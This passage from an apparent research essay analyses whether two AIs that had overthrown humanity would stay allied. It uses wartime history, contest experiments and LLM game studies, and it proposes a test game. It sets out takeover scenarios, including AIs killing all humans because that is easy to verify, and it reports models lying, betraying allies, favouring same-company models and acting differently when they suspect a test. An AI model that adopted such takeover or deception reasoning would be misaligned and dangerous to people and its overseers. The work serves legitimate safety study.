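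In Germany, however, the fear of recruitment came earlier and did its own harm. Byrnes proposed that the victors guard Germany together, and A and B might hope to prevent separate deals by guarding the humans in much the same way. Moscow distrusted Byrnes's proposal partly because it thought the Americans would use it to get the Germans on their side. Similarly, if humans were useful enough for either AI to want them, A would have to wonder whether B's inspectors were looking for weapons or for recruits. Joint guarding should work best when the humans are dangerous to both AIs and useful to neither, which was not true of Germany.

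A defeated side that is useful as an ally can also make victors more cautious. In 395 BC a second Spartan army, under Pausanias, reached Theban territory, but withdrew without a battle after the Athenians arrived and lined up beside the Thebans. Xenophon gives several reasons for the withdrawal, including Lysander's death in an earlier fight, the absence of the Corinthians and the enemy's stronger cavalry, so the Athenians' arrival wasn't the only cause. Their support also didn't prevent the war, which lasted another eight years. Human help for B might deter A from attacking, as it did in the calculation when humans cut A's chance of winning from 70% to 50%, but only if A expected that help before it attacked. Humans who joined B after the attack might change the result of the war, but they would be too late to prevent it.

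After the Second World War, the victors on both sides of the divide recruited Germans into their alliances, but they never fought each other in Germany. Nuclear weapons probably explain this more than the German armies do. Still, the case shows that the defeated can be divided between two alliances without causing a war.

The worst outcome for humans is that A and B agree to destroy them before either can recruit them. Suppose the AIs are evenly matched, and either could raise its chance of winning a war from 50% to 60% by arming humans while the other did nothing. If both armed humans, the odds would be even again, and each would have used resources to arm people who wanted to overthrow it. Both would be better off if there were nobody to recruit. They could agree to leave humans alone, but each would have to keep checking that the other complied. Killing all humans would permanently remove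 the possibility of recruiting them, and it would be much easier to verify.

Victors have sometimes found a gentler way to stop each other from controlling a defeated country. In 1955 the four powers that had divided Germany withdrew their troops from Austria, which then declared permanent neutrality. But Austria had its own government and could resist either side to some extent. Humans whom both AIs had left neutral could not stay neutral if either later decided to use them.

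An agreement to destroy the defeated would fail if one victor expected to gain more from recruiting them than its rival would. Sparta blocked the destruction of Athens at least partly for this reason. It could do so because it led the coalition, and once it had soldiers in the city, attacking Athens would have meant war with Sparta. Thebes and Corinth had their best chance of destroying Athens when it had just surrendered and no victor controlled it yet. Useful humans would face a similar danger immediately after a takeover, before either AI protected them, unless both AIs still needed them to keep the machines running.

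## Experiments on alliances among people and among AI agents

Experimenters can repeat a victory hundreds of times and change one condition at a time, such as the strength of the defeated side, though only in games with small prizes or none. This is impossible with historical cases, so we can't rerun the end of the Peloponnesian War with a weaker Athens to see whether Sparta and Thebes would have quarrelled sooner.

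### When the enemy disappears

In *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), two allies compete with a lone opponent for a prize of 450 tokens. Each player can spend up to 250 tokens, which are not refunded, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If the allies win, some pairs split the prize equally, while others compete for all of it under the same rules. A separate group of students played only this last contest, as strangers, which tested whether fighting side by side made former allies gentler with each other. In the working paper, 240 students played twelve rounds each with changing partners.

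Former allies spent about as much on average fighting over the prize as strangers did. In the last six rounds, former allies spent 76% of the prize's value and strangers spent 80%. Only 24 students played as strangers, so the small difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups spent similar amounts even though 37.5% of former allies said in a questionnaire that they had tried to keep spending low for both players' benefit, compared with about 17% of strangers.

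The working paper and the published version differ on how hard allies fight before they win. In the working paper, the two allies together spent about as much as their opponent, roughly three times what theory predicts for players who care only about money. They spent no less when they knew they would fight each other afterwards. PsyPost's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), a press release on the published version, reports that the allies together spent half as much as their opponent, and even less when they expected a later fight. It also reports that former allies fought each other harder than strangers did, and neither version found that allies stayed loyal after winning.

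Unlike those players, the 282 students in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2015) could choose peace. They played 24 rounds. After a victory, each ally voted to split the prize or fight for it, and a single vote to fight led to a fight nine times out of ten. An equal split gave each player 225 tokens, while a fight cost each of them 165 on average, leaving about 60. Even so, 24.0% of winning pairs fought.

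When the peaceful split was 70 to 30, with chance deciding who would get less, 54.5% of winning pairs fought. Even the smaller share was worth 135 tokens, more than a player could expect from a fight. Ke and colleagues explain this by supposing that people care how they do compared with others. In the earlier calculation, A attacked only when it expected to gain, but many of these students attacked when they could expect to end up with less. An AI that cared only about its own resources would not do that, but one that worried about what its partner might do with the larger share could be quicker to fight than the calculation implies.

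In one version, allies had to declare publicly before the contest whether they meant to share or fight. Almost 89% of the declarations were for sharing, yet 25.4% of winning pairs fought, about the same as without declarations. Players who had spent more than their partner against the common enemy were more likely to choose a fight, by roughly ten percentage points for a gap of 100 tokens. A might similarly resent an equal division if it had contributed most to defeating humanity.

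In all of these experiments, the beaten player left the game, so the results show how allies behave when their defeated opponent is no longer a threat. Three quarters of the pairs still stayed at peace when the split was equal. However, the experimenters enforced the split, so neither player could take the other's share later, and the allies would have been equally strong in a fight. A and B would have no enforcer, and one of them would probably be growing faster.

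The experimenters also assigned the pairs, whereas AIs would choose their own allies. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) found in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* that players who had chosen to form an alliance were better at overcoming the temptation to leave the effort to their partner. AIs might therefore fight humanity more effectively than the assigned pairs fought their opponent, but this finding gives little evidence about whether they would stay together afterwards.

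### When the enemy remains

Researchers in several fields have proposed that people or groups tend to cooperate more when they face the same enemy, which can be a person, a group or a natural danger. De Jaegher (2021) reviews this common-enemy effect in *Common-Enemy Effects*.

*Unity through rivalry* (Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Of the 94 participants, 48 were also told that their pair was competing with another pair for the higher total score, though winning brought no money. This rivalry lasted throughout the experiment. It raised cooperation in the first round with a new partner from 38.7% to 54.9%. Over all rounds, cooperation was 36.2% with a rival and 31.4% without, a difference that could be chance.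 The difference was clearer in the last quarter of the decisions, at 39.1% with a rival and 29.3% without. The rival pair could not harm anyone and never grew weaker, so the experiment tests the effect of rivalry more than of danger.

A more dangerous enemy can make cooperation more or less likely. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016) show this mathematically in *By-product mutualism and the ambiguous effects of harsher environments*. Greater danger can make a player less willing to stop cooperating while its partner is cooperating, because the consequences would be worse. But it can also make a player less willing to start cooperating alone, because one defender can no longer achieve much.

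As an invented example, suppose that two AIs, A and B, can each guard the humans, and that guarding uses 1 unit of an AI's resources. If the threat is mild, each AI loses nothing further when both guard, 2 units when only one does and 4 when neither does. A should then guard whatever B does, because guarding uses 1 unit and saves it 2. If the threat is severe, each loses 9.5 units when only one guards and 10 when neither does. A should still guard if B is guarding. If B is not, A shouldn't guard, because guarding would save it only half a unit. The greater danger therefore makes it possible that neither AI will guard, even though both would be better off if they guarded together.

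De Jaegher (2017), in *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies*, finds that more danger discourages cooperation when defenders depend heavily on each other's efforts and cooperating takes little effort. If the enemy can adapt, as humans would, danger reliably encourages cooperation only when the defenders depend on each other very little. This is a problem for the idea of a containment coalition, which needs a threat that neither AI can contain alone. However, these models cover defenders who neglect a shared defence, not defenders who attack each other.

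Uncertainty about the enemy's strength may matter less. In *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War*, Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026) model two players who each fight the same adversary in separate contests. One player can sometimes make both better off by giving the other part of its budget. They show that, at every level of uncertainty about the adversary's budget, such a gift is certain to benefit both players in some games. A and B might therefore benefit from helping each other against humans whose capabilities they couldn't measure. But the two players in this model never fight each other.

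One experiment did leave the loser some power. Ke and colleagues report that Lacomba and others (2008) let a defeated player destroy some of the resources it had to hand over, which helped to prevent costly conflict. Defeated humans might similarly threaten to wreck power stations, which could persuade A to treat them better without giving it any reason to keep the peace with B.

### Alliances among language models

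Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers negotiate, make promises that nobody enforces, and fight over Europe. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had more than a dozen language models play it. Each ranked model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Promises, scheming and betrayal all occurred without special training.

After each round of negotiation, the players rated one another on a scale from ally to enemy. They generally rated a power worse as its army grew, which suggests that models too become wary of a partner that is growing stronger. OpenAI's o3 was an exception and stayed on good terms with the others even when its army was large. Duffy and colleagues suspected that its friendships made it reluctant to take its allies' territory. When the players couldn't negotiate, o3 outscored another strong model,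 Kimi-K2, by 3.1 points. When they could, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could be due to chance. This comparison of two models is slight evidence that agreements can restrain a strong player without a common enemy.

Duffy and colleagues also tested whether a common enemy could persuade the other powers to be less hostile to it. They started from a position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, gave Turkey one phase of negotiation, and tried each method of persuasion 20 times. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Any softening of the rating "enemy" counted as a success, so the other powers did not necessarily become Turkey's allies. The best persuaders were also large models talking to copies of a small one, whereas after a takeover humans would be trying to persuade AIs more capable than themselves.

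In another game, defeated players have power over the victors. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) ran 999 seven-player games among 49 models. The players talk privately and vote one player out in each of five rounds, and the five losers then choose the winner from the last two. A finalist therefore needs support from players it may have helped to remove, much as A might need help from humans it had defeated. Murphy notes that aggressive play can help a model survive early but may lose it votes at the end.

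The losers were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist made by the same company, even though the players had anonymous names. This preference was strongest among OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points, and Murphy found no clear preference among Anthropic's. The result somewhat supports Ruthenis's idea that similar AIs will favour each other, but voting in a game is much less demanding than sharing a planet. The losers always have the same power, so the games can't show whether finalists would treat each other differently if the losers had less.

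Three other studies address parts of the question. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three agents played ten rounds together, and cooperation collapsed in the last ones. They had no common enemy, so an approaching end can be enough to break up a group. *Human Values Matter* (2026) includes a log from a simulated community whose agents lacked benevolence. One agent sent another a small gift to strengthen their alliance while planning future attacks, and the alliance ended in betrayal. One log is not enough to tell how often this happens. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents share a limited resource, and in some versions one of them is a boss or a king who sees what the others take before it acts. The agents in these versions differ in power, but the weaker ones start out weaker and have not been defeated.

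None of these experiments, with people or language models, varies how much strength a defeated player keeps. The results above also don't show how soon allies betrayed each other after a common rival fell.

### An experiment that would test the question

A suitable game would have three agents (two victors and a loser) and would begin just after the defeat. Each victor starts with 100 units of strength. The loser keeps 0, 5, 10, 20 or 40 units, depending on the version. In each round, the agents divide their strength among growing, guarding and attacking. One victor grows slightly faster than the other, and this shift in power might cause a war. If the victors fight, the loser may recover and take everything, which is more likely the more strength it kept.

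Researchers should record the round in which one victor first attacks the other. If a residual threat holds victors together, this attack should come later when the loser keeps more strength. It might come sooner if the victors begin competing for the loser's help. Each game should stop at a random time, because agents who know which round is last may stop cooperating as it approaches. If a game stops without an attack, researchers know only that peace lasted that long, so they should compare how many pairs are still at peace after each round.

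Suppose half the pairs fight within 20 rounds when the loser keeps nothing, and 35% do when the loser keeps 20 units. With about 170 games in each version, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The five versions would take 850 games, fewer than Murphy ran. Researchers could save money by starting every game from the same position. Duffy and colleagues estimate that replaying one key moment of Diplomacy takes about an eightieth of the text processing that full games need.

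Researchers could then change other rules one at a time:

| Rule to change | What a change in the date of the first attack would show |
|---|---|
| The loser is equally likely to recover whether or not the victors fight | Whether danger alone restrains the victors, or only danger that grows when they split |
| One victor can guard the loser alone | Whether the victors stay together because they need each other's help |
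| The loser can negotiate with each victor in private | Whether the chance of recruitment speeds up the split |
| The victors can pay to eliminate the loser | Whether they remove the threat, and how soon they fight afterwards |
| The victors can't see how much strength the loser kept | Whether suspicion has the same effect as a known threat |

A version for people could change one rule in the game used by Ke and colleagues so that, if the winning allies fought, the beaten player would return with some chance of taking the whole prize. The 70 to 30 split would be the best starting point, because more than half of the pairs with that split fought when the loser was gone, so the threat would have plenty of room to reduce fighting.

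### How far the results would carry over

The students earned about 14 to 25 euros on average, depending on the experiment, and language models have nothing lasting to gain or lose in a game. Murphy warns that behaviour at such low stakes may not carry over to higher ones. Players may betray an ally out of curiosity or because the game seems to call for it. Diplomacy and the television show *Survivor*, on which *Agent Island* is based, are known for betrayal, and the models' training data probably includes a great deal about both.

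Prompts can also change how aggressively a model plays. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompts to discourage a small model from leaving its armies in place, the share of orders to stay put fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. A measured rate of betrayal therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so researchers should repeat the experiment with several wordings of the prompt.

Short games may also make peace look too easy. Ke and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by McBride and Skaperdas in which two players could fight repeatedly. The players were more likely to fight when the future mattered more, because winning once could remove a rival for good. An AI with plans for the next thousand years would have a much stronger reason to remove a rival than a student playing for an hour. But AIs might be able to read each other's code or build a joint successor, and games that leave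 out these options could make peace look too hard.

A model that recognises a test may behave peacefully to seem safe, or ruthlessly because nobody will be hurt. The overall rate of betrayal is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after a real takeover. Comparing versions of the same game is more informative if the model is equally likely to suspect a test in each. That would be hard to ensure if the loser were called "humanity", since a model might spare the humans because it expects people to read the results. Researchers could give the loser a neutral name in the same games and see whether the victors treat it differently.
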